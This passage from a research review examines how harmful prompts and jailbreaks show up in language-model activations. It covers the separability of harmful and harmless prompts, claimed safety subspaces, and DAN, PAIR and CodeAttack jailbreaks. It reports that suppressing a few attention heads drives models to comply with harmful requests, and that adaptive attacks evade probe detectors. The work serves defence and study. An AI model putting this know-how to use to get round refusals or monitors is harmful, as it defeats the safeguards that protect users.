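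The harmful prompts are probably somewhat uniform, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which would usually widen the range of angles. The comparison with harmless prompts exaggerates this uniformity. Llorente-Saguer measured the angles from the direction in which harmless prompts vary most, so the harmless prompts were bound to look spread out.

This may also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. An appendix describes a detector that uses harmful prompts as the reference set. With that detector, the harmful prompts look so spread out that new ones seem more anomalous than harmless prompts do. If so, each group would look spread out along its own top eigenvector and narrower along the other group's. In the later study, the two eigenvectors were 65° apart on average.

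AdvBench's narrow template and shared full stop probably account for much of the remaining compactness. Repeating the measurement on more varied harmful prompts would show how much compactness remains without them.

A larger study suggests that small samples can make harmful and harmless prompts look easier to separate than they are. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts for Vicuna-7B. In a two-dimensional plot of 100 prompts of each type, a straight line could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the two groups overlapped. The researchers conclude that the groups are not linearly separable in most layers, although harmful prompts still gather in one region.

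The plots can't support such a strong conclusion. Principal component plots show the two directions with the most variance, so a gap almost perpendicular to both would be nearly invisible. Gao and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat map so that the distances between them are roughly preserved. A gap that adds little to the total distance barely shows on that map either. Two groups can overlap completely on the map and still be easy to separate in the full space.

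How distinct harmful prompts look also depends on the harmless prompts they are compared with. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that a detector based on entropy trends separated the two less well on Llama-3.1-8B when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench instead of UltraChat, a collection of routine requests. One JailbreakBench prompt labelled harmless requests an email asking a user for their login credentials. Since that label is debatable, we should expect some overlap between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

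### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Some proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own small set of directions, which a developer could protect during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models, mostly by examining their weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used an SVD to find the strongest directions of change. If any weight directions were specific to safety, these were good candidates.

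They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along the candidate directions. Compared with random directions, these directions led models trained on mathematics to solve more problems and models trained on harmful answers to become more harmful. Any training along these directions seems to have a large effect.

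The researchers also tried removing the candidate directions after training on a mixture that was 20% harmful. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and did less damage to mathematical ability. These experiments are causal, because they change the weights and measure behaviour, and they count strongly against using these particular subspaces as a safety filter.

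The evidence about activations is less direct. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions, which seems to contradict the success of labelled probes. They measured how much the directions that hold most of the squared length in one set of activations overlap with those of another set. This measure can miss a difference that a probe would find easily. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along a second, and harmful prompts sit one unit higher along the second. The groups are then ten standard deviations apart along the second direction, so a probe would separate them almost perfectly. But the first direction holds about 99% of the squared length in both groups, so their dominant subspaces would be identical by this measure.

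The dominant subspaces can therefore overlap even when there is a clear harm direction, if that direction has little variance. This is a problem for spectral methods in particular, because they search the dominant directions. The 82° angle that Llorente-Saguer reports may be a sign of the same problem.

### What survives a jailbreak

If a jailbreak works by hiding harm from the model, the harm signal should disappear from the activations. If it works by blocking refusal, the signal should remain. *HARC* reports both patterns in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack:

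| Jailbreak | Method | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Remains | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Suppressed | Remains |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR's result is surprising because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. A strong projection on the refusal direction in this layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. A detector that used only the harm signal in the prompt would miss PAIR and CodeAttack. The harm signal returned during the first 32 tokens of the reply, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack, so a defender might catch these attacks by also checking the reply's activations. These results are all decoding evidence, since they come from projections on fitted directions.

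In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal signal to individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. Jailbreaks suppressed about 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers. Another 17 to 19 heads, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to jailbreaks than to plain harmful requests.

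The causal test of the suppressed heads is convincing. Pushing the outputs of eight of these heads away from the refusal direction made Llama-3 comply with 95% of plain harmful requests that the models normally refuse, and Llama-2 with 82%. Doing the same to about 20 random heads produced rates of 4% and 10%. Suppressing the eight heads is therefore enough to cause a jailbreak, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

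The evidence for a lasting harm signal is weaker. Under attack, average activation in the middle layers was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests on Llama-2, and 72% on Llama-3. This average ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it. Yin and colleagues also describe what survives the attack as harmful features, but they measured activations along directions derived from refusal.

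Yin and colleagues divided each head's activation between the words of the harmful request and the words of the jailbreak template around it. The request had similar effects on both kinds of head, but the template strongly suppressed one kind and strongly activated the other. Much of the surviving signal is therefore a response to the jailbreak's wording rather than to the request. That could still help a detector, but a harmless request in the same template might also trigger the detector.

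Gao and colleagues explain jailbreaks on Vicuna differently. They found that jailbreaks move activations out of the region where harmful prompts gather, beginning in the early layers. Less than 40% of jailbreak activations stayed inside it. They also shifted the activations of plain harmful prompts by varying distances in random directions. The model resisted over 99% of these prompts without a shift, and fewer as the shift grew. This is a causal experiment, but a large random shift could disrupt the model in many ways, so it doesn't establish that jailbreaks succeed by leaving the region. Their defence, which pulls extreme activation values back towards normal, is better evidence for this. It stopped over 98% of attacks on average, with less than a 2% loss in general ability.

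The two studies agree that jailbreaks act early in the model. They appear to disagree about whether the harm signal survives, but they measured different things. Suppose harmless prompts are centred on (0, 0), and harmful ones lie within 3 units of (10, 0). A jailbreak at (8, 15) is far outside the harmful region, but its projection on the harm direction is 8. Gao and colleagues would count it as having escaped, even though most of the signal would remain in a projection like the ones Yin and colleagues used. The models also differ, and Vicuna is much easier to jailbreak than either Llama model.

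A signal that remains detectable in jailbreaks aimed at the model may not be detectable when an attacker adapts to the defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that a middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.
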